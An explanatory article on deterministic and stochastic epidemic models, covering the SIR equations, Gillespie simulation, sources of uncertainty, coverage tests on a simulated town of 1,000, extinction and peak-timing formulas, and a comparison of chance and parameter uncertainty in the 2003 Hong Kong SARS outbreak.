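# Stochastic and deterministic epidemic models, and error bars from coarse case counts

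## Deterministic and stochastic epidemic models, and what an error bar covers

A compartmental model of an epidemic sorts a population into states, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and gives the rates at which people move between them. Epidemiologists have worked with such models since the 1920s, and health agencies use them to project cases, hospital demand and deaths. A modeller can run the same model deterministically or stochastically. The deterministic version is a set of differential equations that gives one curve for each choice of parameters. In the stochastic version, infections and recoveries happen by chance, so the curve differs from run to run even when the parameters stay the same.

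A published projection usually shows a curve with a shaded band around it, but the picture alone does not indicate what the band includes. McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, plotted ten simulated years of daily deaths from each of three versions of one model. The first version was deterministic, with different parameters on each run. The second was stochastic, with fixed parameters. The third was stochastic and also had varying parameters, and its runs spread much more widely than those of the other two. A 95% band around the first set of runs would cover only variation in the parameters, a band around the second would cover only chance variation, and a band around the third would cover both.

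Plotting the results of a stochastic model can also lose information. The usual method is to run the model many times and plot the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles for each day separately. If the runs peak in different weeks, the median curve can be much flatter than a typical run. McCabe and colleagues found this problem in projections of intensive care demand under two policies, one with restrictions on fixed dates and the other with restrictions that started when patient numbers reached a threshold. The two median curves were very similar, but half of the runs under the first policy exceeded an assumed capacity of 1,500 beds, compared with 70% under the second.

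### The SIR equations

The standard starting point is the SIR model. In a closed population of N people, let S be the number susceptible at time t, I the number infectious and R the number recovered and immune. (The letter R also stands for the reproduction number, an old and unhelpful overlap.) The equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. It combines how often people meet with how often a meeting passes on the infection. If everyone mixes evenly, S/N is the share of those meetings that are with someone still susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the chance per day that an infectious person recovers, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days.

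A constant γ implies that infectious periods follow an exponential distribution, with many very short ones and a few very long ones. Real infectious periods don't follow this pattern. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, give the example of influenza, whose infectious period is about four days, plus or minus one or two. A fixed period would probably be more realistic than an exponential one. Modellers keep the exponential distribution mostly because it makes the mathematics easy.

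Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I(0)e^(rt), with growth rate r = β − γ. Over the same early period one infectious person infects β others per day for an average of 1/γ days, which gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. Substituting β = r + γ links the two:

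R0 = 1 + r/γ

D'Agostino McGowan, Grantz and Murray (2021) give an example in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* with a growth rate, r, of 0.1 per day (a doubling about every seven days) and an infectious period of five days. R0 is then 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. With an infectious period of ten days, the same growth rate would give an R0 of 2. Early case counts can provide an estimate of r, but the infectious period has to come from another source, and any uncertainty about it makes R0 uncertain too.

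### The same model as a random process

The stochastic version keeps β and γ but replaces the smooth flows with single events. S, I and R are now whole numbers, and only two kinds of event can change them. An infection lowers S by one and raises I by one, at rate βSI/N. A recovery lowers I by one and raises R by one, at rate γI. A rate here is a probability per unit of time, so the chance of an infection in a very short interval dt is βSI/N × dt. The process is a continuous-time Markov chain because events can occur at any moment and their rates depend only on the present state.

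The standard way to simulate such a chain comes from chemistry. *Exact Stochastic Simulation of Coupled Chemical Reactions* (Gillespie, 1977) uses two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each event, one to determine when it occurs and the other to determine which kind of event it is.

SISMID's *Stochastic SIR models*, course notes from a summer institute on infectious disease modelling, uses starting values of 998 people susceptible, one infectious and one recovered, with β = 0.5 per day and γ = 1/7 per day. These values are convenient for showing one step.

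1. Compute the rates. Infection has rate 0.5 × 998 × 1/1,000 = 0.499 per day and recovery has rate 1/7 = 0.143. The total is 0.642.
2. Draw the waiting time. It follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/0.642, or about 1.56 days. If the first random number is 0.30, the wait is ln(1/0.30)/0.642 = 1.88 days.
3. Choose the event. Infection has probability 0.499/0.642 = 0.78 and recovery 0.22. If the second random number is 0.60, it falls below 0.78 and the event is an infection.
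4. Update the state to 997, 2 and 1, move the clock forward by 1.88 days, and go back to the first step. The new total rate is 1.28 per day, so the next wait will average about 0.78 days.

The run stops when nobody is infectious. Although R0 is 3.5 in this example, there was a 22% chance that the one infectious person would recover before infecting anyone, ending the run at the first event.

Gillespie's method simulates the model exactly, but it is slow because each infection and recovery needs its own step. A run that infects 900 people takes about 1,800 steps. A common shortcut is tau-leaping, which moves time forward in fixed steps, say of a day, and draws the numbers of infections and recoveries in each step from Poisson distributions. It treats the rates as constant within each step. If the step is too long, that assumption fails, and the simulation can produce more recoveries than there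 were infectious people.

### Why the two versions agree when numbers are large

Suppose the rates imply an average of ten infections today. The actual number will vary with a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2, which is 32% of the average. If the rates imply an average of 10,000 infections, the standard deviation is about 100, or 1%. Each infection still depends on chance, but with so many infections the random variations nearly cancel relative to the total.

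Britton and Pardoux give the exact version of this argument, a law of large numbers. As N grows, the proportions S/N and I/N in the random model converge to the solution of the SIR equations over any fixed period. The theorem requires that the infectious people start as a fixed share of the population. This condition matters in practice because an outbreak that starts from one case does not meet it. One case is a share that shrinks to zero as N grows, and if the equations start with no infection, they stay there. They describe such an outbreak fairly well only once it has infected a noticeable fraction of the population, and some outbreaks die out before then. For this early period, *Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling* (2021) recommends a branching process, a random model in which each case independently produces its own number of new cases. Early outbreaks come first on most lists of situations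 that call for a stochastic model. The *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* adds small or closed populations, such as households and schools, and any question about the distribution of outbreak sizes.

The deterministic curve is close to the average of the random runs when many people are infectious, but the match is not exact. The average rate of infection depends on the average of the product S × I, while the deterministic equations use the product of the averages. These two quantities differ in a growing epidemic because the runs that are ahead have more infectious people and fewer susceptible ones. Gillespie draws the same distinction for molecules and notes that exact agreement is rare outside very simple systems.

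### Four sources of uncertainty

**Parameter uncertainty** is not knowing the true values of quantities such as β and γ. Either type of model can represent it if it is run once for each of many plausible sets of values. The SISMID notes give an example with a deterministic model. An R0 interval of 1.7 to 1.9 and a six-day infection imply transmission rates between 0.283 and 0.317, and running the model with a hundred rates drawn from that range produces a hundred smooth curves. The result is only as good as the input range. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues recomputed an early estimate of R0 for the COVID-19 virus, 5.8 with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 7.7, which was based on growth rates between 0.21 and 0.30 per day. When they used a range of 0.05 to 0.16 from another analysis of Wuhan data and kept everything else the same, R0 was 2.3, with an interval of 1.6 to 3.3 that does not overlap the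 first.

**Process noise** is variation in the epidemic itself, caused by chance in who infects whom and when. Only a stochastic model can represent it, and it remains even when the parameters are known perfectly. It is different from Monte Carlo error, which comes from running too few simulations. In the R0 example above, Monte Carlo error was 0.035 with 10,000 runs and about a tenth of that with a million.

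**Observation noise** enters when infections turn into reported cases. Both types of model need an added reporting step to include it. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (2025), for example, scales the simulated number infected to account for infections that testing misses, then adds random error. Scaling is difficult with real data because a change in the share of infections reported can look just like a change in transmission.

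Many studies model an epidemic as a deterministic curve plus independent random error on each data point. This treats all noise as observation noise and leaves out chance in transmission. Ten extra chance infections this week lead to more infections next week and shift the whole curve, whereas ten lost laboratory reports leave the epidemic itself unchanged. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) criticises this approach because independent errors miss the strong dependence from one day to the next and the variation in when the peak arrives. The errors also had to be unrealistically large to match the spread of real stochastic runs.

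**Structural uncertainty** is not knowing whether the model has the right form. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues fed the same COVID-19 inputs, with the higher range of growth rates, into an SIR model and an SEIR model, which adds an "exposed" state for people who are infected but cannot yet infect others. The SIR model gave an R0 of 2.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.9), and the SEIR model gave 5.5 (4.3 to 7.1). Both intervals account for unknown parameters but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. They consider SEIR the better choice for COVID-19, but early in a new epidemic there may be little evidence for choosing between models. Assumptions about future behaviour and policy also add structural uncertainty, and may well matter most for a projection months ahead.

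| Source | Deterministic model | Stochastic model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Yes, with many parameter sets | Yes, with many parameter sets |
| Process noise | No | Yes |
| Observation noise | With an added reporting step | With an added reporting step |
| Structural uncertainty | Only by comparing several models | Only by comparing several models |

A stochastic model is not automatically more complete than a deterministic one. If its parameters are fixed and it has no reporting step, its error band covers only process noise. Papers also label uncertainty differently. *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* (Zelner, Riou and colleagues, 2021) uses "stochastic uncertainty" for chance in both transmission and reporting, so the phrase in a figure caption may not show which of the two the modellers included.

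### Poisson and negative binomial counts

Case counts are whole numbers, and a model must specify how much they vary around their expected value. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a fixed period when events occur independently at a known average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so if a model predicts 100 cases, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, and about 95% of counts should fall between 80 and 120.

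Real counts usually vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Infections come in clusters, and testing differs from one day to the next. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, the dispersion k, and variance

mean + mean²/k

With a mean of 100 and k = 10, the variance is 100 + 10,000/10 = 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 33. The 95% range now runs from roughly 45 to 175. A smaller k means more spread, and as k becomes very large the distribution approaches the Poisson. A negative binomial can arise when the mean of a Poisson varies randomly from one period to the next, following a gamma distribution.

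Transmission can produce the same distribution independently of reporting. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty*, Wu and Fu (2026) simulate the SIR model in steps of one infectious period. Time is measured in infectious periods, so γ is 1. They draw the new infections in each step from a negative binomial with mean βSI/N and with k equal to the number of people currently infectious. If each case causes two new infections on average, one infectious person gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which is larger than the mean. With 100 infectious people, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 24, or 12% of the mean. A Poisson count with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 14.

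### What the interval is for, and how often it is right

If the average of 100 cases a day is known exactly, its confidence interval is a single point, but tomorrow's count can still land anywhere from 80 to 120 under the Poisson rule, or from 45 to 175 under the negative binomial one. A range for the count is called a prediction interval. More data can make a confidence interval arbitrarily narrow, but a prediction interval always includes the noise in the next observation. Credible intervals, which Bayesian studies report for parameters in place of confidence intervals, also leave out this noise. If a reader uses a 95% interval for R0 to predict next week's cases, the count will fall outside the predicted range far more often than one week in twenty. For this reason, Zelner and colleagues recommend prediction intervals for model-based forecasts, along with plots of whole simulated trajectories.

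An error band can also be calculated for the wrong quantity. The I in the SIR equations is prevalence, the number of people infectious at one moment. Surveillance systems mostly report incidence, the number of new cases in an interval such as a day or a week. In the model, new infections occur at the rate βSI/N. With β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 and 1,000 people infectious early in an epidemic, there are about 300 new infections and 200 recoveries a day, so prevalence rises by about 100 a day. Only the 300 new infections are comparable with a daily case count, after allowing for delays and missed infections.

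Coverage is the share of intervals, over many uses of the same method, that contain the true value or the later observation. For 95% intervals, it should be close to 95%. An interval from zero to the whole population would always contain the number of people infected, so coverage is informative only together with the interval's width.

Testing intervals for a parameter requires simulated data, because nobody knows the true growth rate r of a real epidemic. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) reports such a test, using 500 simulated epidemics with records of 20 to 50 time points and a 95% interval for r in each. If the intervals had their stated coverage, about 25 of the 500 would miss the true value, and chance variation would usually keep the number between 15 and 35. Misses were more common with shorter records and noisier counts. Prediction intervals are easier to check,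 because the predicted count arrives a week or two later.

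## A simulated town of 1,000: when chance changes a projection

In *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, Chiara Mattamira and Olivia Prosper Feldman tested how often intervals for the transmission and recovery rates contained the true values. They used Gillespie's method to simulate SIR outbreaks in a town of 1,000 people. They picked 16 pairs of rates to cover diseases such as influenza, measles, COVID-19 and SARS, with average infectious periods of 3 to 14 days and an R0 between 1.2 and 14.3. The data were the number of people infectious on each day, with no missed cases, delays or other observation noise, so the test isolates the effect of chance in transmission and recovery.

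For each pair of rates they went through the same steps.

1. Simulate 100 outbreaks with the true rates.
2. Fit the deterministic SIR equations to each outbreak, which gives an estimate of β and γ.
3. Treat that estimate as if it were the truth, generate 1,000 artificial data sets from it, and fit the equations to each of those.
4. Draw the joint region for β and γ that holds 68% of the new estimates, and check whether the true pair lies inside.

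A sound method should capture the true pair in about 68 of the 100 outbreaks. With 100 trials, any count from 59 to 77 is compatible with that rate.

The methods differ in the third step. The standard method uses independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of, for example, 10% or 20% of each day's fitted value. Mattamira and Feldman compared this with full stochastic simulation, errors resampled from stochastic runs, and a smooth curve shifted in time and scaled in height. The table gives the coverage of the 68% regions for five of the 16 pairs and the range across all 16.

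| R0 | Full stochastic simulation | Gaussian noise, 10% | Gaussian noise, 20% | Resampled errors | Shifted and scaled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 77% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 75% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 78% |
| 4.0 (ten-day infectious period) | 67% | 4% | 19% | 4% | 75% |
| 8.0 (five-day infectious period) | 63% | 24% | 55% | 4% | 63% |
| 14.3 | 64% | 26% | 74% | 1% | 66% |
| All 16 pairs | 63–77% | 0–28% | 1–74% | 0–5% | 60–79% |

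With 10% noise, a region that should have contained the true rates two-thirds of the time contained them at most about a quarter of the time. More noise improved coverage, but the amount needed depended on R0. Noise of 20% was enough at an R0 of 14.3, but at an R0 of 2.9, coverage became acceptable only when the noise exceeded about 80%. With Gaussian errors that large, roughly one in ten simulated counts would be negative.

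The estimates also varied far more than the standard method implies. When Mattamira and Feldman fitted 1,000 stochastic outbreaks generated from one set of true rates, the standard deviation of the fitted β was 9.6% of its mean, compared with 1.0% for data sets with 10% Gaussian noise. For the recovery rate, the figures were 4.8% and 1.9%. The gap is much wider for β, probably because an outbreak that takes off late by chance resembles one with slower transmission when the equations are fitted.

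An error of this kind can carry over into policy advice. In a separate example, they found 100 pairs of rates that fitted one cumulative case record about equally well, then simulated a 60% cut in transmission after the first week for each pair. The projected fall in total cases ranged from slight to about 75%.

### Why errors of the right size still failed

The resampling test replaces the arbitrary noise levels of 10% and 20% with noise estimated from the data. Mattamira and Feldman collected the differences between stochastic runs and the deterministic curve, grouped them by the number infectious and by whether the peak had passed, and drew from the matching group for each day. The errors then had nearly the right size and skew at every stage of the epidemic. On a plot, the artificial data looked much like the stochastic runs, but coverage was between 0 and 5%.

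The resampling destroyed the order of the errors. Suppose early luck puts an outbreak with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 three days ahead of the deterministic curve. At a growth rate of 0.3 per day, its count will be about 2.5 times the curve's value throughout the exponential phase. After the peak, it will be below the curve for weeks. Independent draws scatter the daily counts above and below the curve, so a fit to fifty days averages out most of the error. Fifty independent errors of 10% leave an uncertainty of 10%/√50, or 1.4%, in the overall level. If each day's error instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically, fifty days carry about as much information as two or three independent ones.

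Resampled errors did worse than plain Gaussian noise in most of the comparisons, probably because averaging runs with different peak dates flattens the curve, as taking the median does. Errors taken from those runs would then bias every fit in the same direction, so the narrow region would be in the wrong place.

The shifted and scaled curve worked because it kept the points in order. Mattamira and Feldman made each artificial data set by moving the smooth fitted curve earlier or later by a random number of days and multiplying it by a random factor. They drew the two numbers together because runs that peaked early also tended to peak high. These two numbers per outbreak were enough to bring coverage close to that of the full simulation, although coverage was a little high for some pairs. They took the distribution of shifts and factors from stochastic simulations, so the method saves computing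 time but still requires a stochastic model.

*The signal is not flushed away* (2025) supports the same conclusion with wastewater data. It tests methods for estimating the reproduction number in small populations, again on simulated epidemics. The stochastic version of its model was more accurate than the deterministic version and had wider intervals. Coverage was also closer to the stated level, though the 80% intervals still contained the true value slightly less than 80% of the time.

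### The chance that an outbreak dies out

Chance mattered so much partly because a town of 1,000 is small. The number of people infectious at the start and the value of R0 also matter, and both effects have exact formulas.

Suppose one person is infectious and nearly everyone else is susceptible. The next event is an infection with probability β/(β + γ) or a recovery with probability γ/(β + γ). Let q be the chance that the outbreak eventually dies out by luck. A recovery ends it at once. An infection leaves two infectious people, each with a separate chain of cases, and both chains have to die out, which has probability q². So

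q = γ/(β + γ) + q² × β/(β + γ)

This has two solutions, q = 1 and q = γ/β, which is 1/R0. If R0 is above 1, the smaller solution is the right one; otherwise extinction is certain. With n infectious people there are n independent chains, and all of them must fail:

probability of extinction = (1/R0)^n

For the SISMID example, with an R0 of 3.5, the formula gives a 29% chance that the outbreak dies out early, including a 22% chance that it ends at the first event. With an R0 of 1.5, the chance of dying out early is 67% if the outbreak starts from one case, 13% from five and 1.7% from ten.

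These figures depend strongly on the assumption that infectious periods are exponentially distributed. Britton and Lindenstrand (2008), in *Epidemic modelling*, give the general formula for periods that vary more or less than this. If everyone is infectious for exactly the same time, the chance of extinction from one case falls from 67% to 42% at an R0 of 1.5, and from 33% to 6% at an R0 of 3. The length of the latent period has no effect. Real infectious periods tend to vary less than exponential ones, which alone would often make 1/R0 too high an estimate, but superspreading raises the true chance of extinction.

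The total size of an outbreak has a distribution with two humps because some outbreaks go extinct early. In a large epidemic, the final share infected, z, solves 1 − z = e^(−R0 z), which gives 58% for an R0 of 1.5. The deterministic equations, started with one case in the town of 1,000, would project about 580 infections. In the stochastic version, about two runs in three die out after a few cases, and the rest infect around 580 people. The average over all runs is near 200, but few runs come close to that total. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models*, computed the full probability distribution for a population of 100 with an R0 of 6, which also had two humps. A mean with a symmetrical error bar of any width is a poor summary of such a distribution.

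### How far prevalence can stray during growth

With 44 infectious people and an R0 of 1.5, the chance of extinction is about two in a hundred million, but the size of the outbreak a few weeks later is still quite uncertain.

While susceptible people remain plentiful, average prevalence grows from n as n e^(rt), with r = β − γ. Each infectious person causes events at a total rate of β + γ, and each event moves prevalence up or down by one. In a short interval ds around time s, these events add (β + γ) n e^(rs) ds to the variance. The deviation then grows with the epidemic, so by time t its contribution to the variance has been through a factor of e^(2r(t − s)). Adding up the contributions from time 0 to t and dividing by the square of the average gives the relative variance:

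relative variance = (R0 + 1)/(R0 − 1) × (1 − e^(−rt))/n

The same result follows from the exact mean and second moment in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017). The square root of this result is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The term in the middle starts at zero and rises towards 1, reaching one half after one doubling time and three quarters after two. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the first few generations of cases, when there are too few people for chance differences to average out. Those early differences persist as the epidemic grows, so the absolute spread keeps increasing but levels off as a percentage of the average.

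For an R0 of 1.5, the first factor is 2.5/0.5 = 5. If 44 people are infectious at the start, the coefficient of variation levels off at √(5/44), or 0.34, so about one outbreak in three ends up more than 34% from the average. If 1,000 are infectious at the start, it levels off at 0.07. The next table shows how this limit changes with R0.

| R0 | Limit of the coefficient of variation, n = 44 | Limit of the coefficient of variation, n = 1,000 | Chance of extinction from 10 cases |
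|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 1.7% |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 61% |

As R0 approaches 1, the limit goes to infinity. This matters less for a short forecast, because the growth rate also goes to zero and the epidemic takes ever longer to get near the limit. With a five-day infectious period and 44 people infectious, the coefficient of variation after 30 days is 0.33 at an R0 of 1.5, 0.46 at 1.1 and 0.52 at exactly 1. The size of the noise relative to the trend changes more. At 1.1, the average number infectious rises from 44 to about 80 over the month, with a standard deviation of 37, so runs that shrink are not unusual. Someone watching such a run could easily conclude that R0 was below 1.

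When the reproduction number is exactly 1, the relative variance is 2βt/n, which grows in proportion to time. The deterministic equations give no epidemic in this case. In the stochastic model, every outbreak eventually dies out, but some become large first. In *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, Krapivsky and Redner describe outbreak sizes as having a power-law tail, with an average that grows as the cube root of the population. A population a thousand times larger would therefore have outbreaks ten times larger on average.

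The deterministic curve also needs correcting for outbreaks that start from a single case. It follows the average over all runs, including those that died out, so the surviving runs are larger than the curve on average. At an R0 of 1.5, only a third of runs survive, and they end up three times as large as the curve on average. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, that is a head start of 11 days. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) points out that this contradicts a common belief that chance slows early growth. Real case counts come only from outbreaks that took hold, so a modeller who fits the equations to the first weeks of an epidemic may mistake this head start for faster transmission.

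### A random delay, and the date of the peak

Krapivsky and Redner write that an epidemic which escapes early extinction becomes effectively deterministic. This is true of the epidemic's shape and final size in a large population, but not of its timing.

The argument starts with the early luck that the epidemic carries along. Divide prevalence by e^(rt), and in a growing outbreak the result settles down to a constant, usually called W. It differs from one outbreak to the next, and it is zero if the outbreak dies out. Prevalence in the exponential phase is then W e^(rt), whereas the deterministic curve is n e^(rt). The two curves have the same shape, and the stochastic one is ahead of the other by

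τ = (ln W − ln n)/r

days, or behind it if τ is negative. Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, set this out for the SIR model and compute the distribution of τ for more complicated ones.

Barbour and Reinert (2013), in *Approximating the epidemic curve*, prove that W is the only randomness that remains in a large population. If an outbreak starts from one case and does not die out, the share of people still susceptible at time (ln N − ln W + u)/r converges to a fixed curve in u as N grows, uniformly over the whole epidemic. The theorem covers many patterns of infectiousness over time, not just the exponential infectious period. *Escape from the boundary in Markov population processes* (2013) proves a similar result for a wider class of population models.

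The formula separates the waiting time into two parts. The first, ln N/r, is 69 days for a town of 1,000 and 138 days for a city of a million at a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The second, ln W/r, is random and does not depend on N, so a larger population smooths out the daily bumps in the curve but doesn't make the date of the peak more predictable. In Mattamira and Feldman's simulations, the spread of the time shifts was about the same for populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, while the spread of the height factors shrank as the population grew.

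In the SIR model, W follows an exponential distribution among outbreaks that start from one case and survive, and the middle 95% of its logarithm spans about 5 units. The 95% range for the peak date is therefore about 5/r days wide, where r is the daily growth rate, or 50 days when r is 0.1, even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. In *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions*, Curran-Sebastian, Pellis and colleagues (2023) looked at a city of 10 million with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of seven days. Their better approximation gave a 34-day window around a peak at about day 111, compared with 35 days from the 5/r rule. A second approximation, with tails that were too long, gave 48 days.

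A range this wide applies to a forecaster who knows only the date one infection arrived. As the outbreak grows, the forecaster can tell from the case count how far ahead or behind it is. Suppose 44 people are now infectious, with an R0 of 1.5 and a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The coefficient of variation of 0.34 gives the peak date a standard deviation of about 3.4 days. With 1,000 people infectious, the standard deviation is less than a day. A projection should therefore start from an estimate of how many people are infectious today, not from the supposed date of the first case.

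Curran-Sebastian and colleagues also asked when a modeller can switch from the stochastic model to the deterministic equations. They required the extinction probability and the coefficient of variation to be within 0.001 of their final values, and in their example this happened after 34 days, when the average outbreak had 125 cases. By then the uncertainty from the early phase has stopped growing in relative terms, but it is still there, so the switch is valid only if the modeller carries the distribution of start dates forward. A single run of the equations from exactly 125 infectious people would omit this uncertainty, which amounts to a coefficient of variation of 0.15.

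The theorem also provides a fast way to simulate large epidemics. Morris and colleagues solve the equations once, then make many copies of the curve and shift each by a random τ. In an example from Curran-Sebastian and colleagues, 100,000 exact simulations of the early phase took about 20 minutes, or five and a half hours with a stricter threshold for the switch, while the better approximation took 25 seconds with either threshold. However, the method is meant for large populations. When Morris and colleagues tested it on a model with an R0 of 1.7, the computed shifts differed clearly from the simulated ones at N = 1,000 and only slightly at 10,000. In a town of 1,000, the height of the peak also varies, so Mattamira and Feldman had to scale their curves as well as shift them.

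Errors in timing cause large errors in numbers wherever the curve is steep. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, a curve that runs 13 days late is too low by a factor of 3.7 throughout the exponential phase. Rojas-Venegas and colleagues found that uncertainty about prevalence was greatest around the peak and small at the start and end. A fixed percentage on either side of the deterministic curve can't reproduce that pattern or show that a hospital might face nearly the same peak three weeks earlier.

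### When the equations are enough

How much chance matters depends on its size relative to the other uncertainties in the forecast. Suppose a two-week projection uses an R0 of 1.5 and an estimated growth rate of 0.1 per day, with a standard error of 0.02. Over 14 days, that error alone makes prevalence uncertain by about 28%. If 1,000 people are infectious at the start, chance contributes 6%. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the total is 29%, and leaving chance out makes almost no difference. If 44 people are infectious at the start, chance contributes 29% and the total is about 41%. An error band that included only the uncertainty in the growth rate would then be about 30% too narrow.

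In general, leaving chance out narrows the band by only about 5% when chance contributes a third as much uncertainty as the other sources combined. This assumes that the standard error of the growth rate is right, but the coverage experiment shows that it can easily be too small if the modeller fitted the curve assuming independent daily errors. An epidemic may therefore be large enough to project with the deterministic equations while its early data still need a stochastic model for the fit.

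Wong, Weiner and colleagues, who advised Illinois in 2020, considered deterministic equations justified when the number of people involved is much larger than one and changes by only a small fraction from day to day (*Modeling COVID-19 dynamics in Illinois under non-pharmaceutical interventions*, 2020). Chicago met these conditions. An early stay-at-home order had kept numbers low in the rural regions, and the estimates for some of them were at the limit of what the equations could describe. Below that limit, the equations still produce a fraction of an infectious person, which can later start a new wave in the model when the real outbreak might have ended. Adding the rural regions together made the curve smoother, but the total is a poor guide to any one county.

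The deterministic equations are enough for the average course of an established epidemic with many hundreds of people infectious, in a population that mixes widely, with a reproduction number clearly above 1. They also work for a declining epidemic until few people are infectious. With a reproduction number of 0.8 and a five-day infectious period, 1,000 infectious people become about 90 on average after two months, and the coefficient of variation rises to 0.30. Britton and Lindenstrand add that the size of a major outbreak hardly depends on the randomness of the latent and infectious periods, so the equations can also be used to estimate that size.

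A stochastic model is necessary if any of these conditions holds:

- Few people are infectious. During growth, chance alone can eventually exceed 10% of prevalence if the starting number is below 100 × (R + 1)/(R − 1), where R is the current reproduction number. That is 300 people for an R of 2 and 500 for 1.5.
- R is close to 1. The same threshold is 2,100 people at an R of 1.1 and 4,100 at 1.05, and over a few weeks chance can hide the direction of the trend.
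- The group is small or the period is short, conditions that Wu and Fu also mention. In the example with 44 infectious people there are about 13 new infections a day, and a Poisson count with that mean has a standard deviation of 27%.
- The question is whether an outbreak will die out, whether an imported case will start one, or when an outbreak that is still small will peak. For the peak date this applies even in a city of 10 million.

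## SARS in Hong Kong, 2003: chance compared with unknown parameters

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, struck Hong Kong between March and May 2003 and killed about 15% of known patients. In *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023) used the outbreak to compare process noise (their "aleatoric" uncertainty) with parameter uncertainty (their "epistemic" uncertainty). They conclude that forecasts that include only parameter uncertainty greatly understate the risk of a large epidemic. An outbreak happens only once, so they could not measure its process noise directly and had to calculate it from a model.

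Their model is a branching process, so each case infects others independently of the rest. A person infected at time l does so at time t at the rate

ρ(t) × ν(t − l)

for as long as the infectious period lasts. The function ν describes how infectiousness rises and falls after infection, and ρ(t) describes how much transmission there is in the whole population on a given date. If people stay infectious long enough, ρ is on the same scale as the reproduction number. The infectious period can have any distribution, not just the exponential one. The model ignores the depletion of susceptible people, which is harmless for SARS because the disease reached only a tiny share of Hong Kong's population.

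### How variance builds up over generations

Penn and colleagues split the variance of prevalence into three parts: variance from how long the first case stays infectious, variance from how many people that case infects and when, and variance within the chains of infection those people start. Each chain has its own first case, so its variance splits in the same way, and the uncertainty at any date includes the uncertainty from all earlier generations.

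A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose everyone is infectious for the same time, which removes the first part, and cases come in equally spaced generations. Each person infects a Poisson number of others with mean R. Generation n then has R^n cases on average, and its variance is

V(n) = R × (R^(n−1))² + R × V(n−1)

The first term is the luck of the first case. The number of people that case infects has variance R, and each extra infection adds R^(n−1) cases to generation n on average. The second term adds up the variance of the R chains that follow. With an R of 1.5, the figures are:

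| Generation | Average cases | Variance | Variance divided by average | Share of variance inherited through later chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 16 | 4.8 | 53% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 100 | 13 | 62% |
| 10 | 58 | 6,500 | 113 | 66% |

The inherited share grows because the first case infects people only once, while every later generation adds its own random variation and passes it on. In this simplified model, the share settles at 1/R when R is above 1, which is two thirds at an R of 1.5 and half at an R of 2. It approaches 100% when R is 1 or less. Generation intervals that vary from case to case make the share somewhat larger. Inherited variance therefore dominates most clearly in epidemics where R stays near 1.

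The fourth column shows why case totals are overdispersed even though each person's number of infections is Poisson. The number of cases in the first generation is Poisson. The number in the second is Poisson with a mean that depends on the size of the first, and because that size is random, the variance exceeds the mean. Penn and colleagues prove that, for any infectious period, the variance of the case count without the initial case exceeds its mean as soon as the people infected by that case have had a chance to infect others.

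They also simulated an epidemic with Poisson infections and a transmission rate that swings between 0.4 and 2.4 about every 42 days. The second wave was smaller than the first on average but had a higher variance, because it started from the number of cases left by the first wave, which was itself very uncertain. If each wave's case count had followed a Poisson distribution, the smaller wave would have had the lower variance.

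### Six times larger, or 1.3 times as uncertain

For Hong Kong, Penn and colleagues fitted the model to 114 daily counts of symptom onsets. They let ρ(t) drift from day to day and set the infectiousness curve equal to the distribution of generation intervals. The fitted curve followed the data closely, with a narrow band for parameter uncertainty.

They then reran the epidemic from its first case, using the upper limit of the interval for ρ(t) as a pessimistic path and the lower limit as an optimistic one. On the pessimistic path the outbreak could have died out, but it could also have been more than six times as large as the real one. On the optimistic path it would have been at most about as large as the real one.

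They also forecast the epidemic from day 60, given the earlier counts. They simulated forwards with ρ fixed at either 0.38 or 0.83, the ends of its 95% interval. The band for parameter uncertainty alone contained the later counts. Adding chance made the forecast 1.3 times as uncertain.

The sixfold figure compares an upper limit with the outbreak that occurred. The 1.3 figure compares the uncertainty of one forecast with and without chance, so only it isolates the uncertainty a forecaster would miss by leaving chance out.

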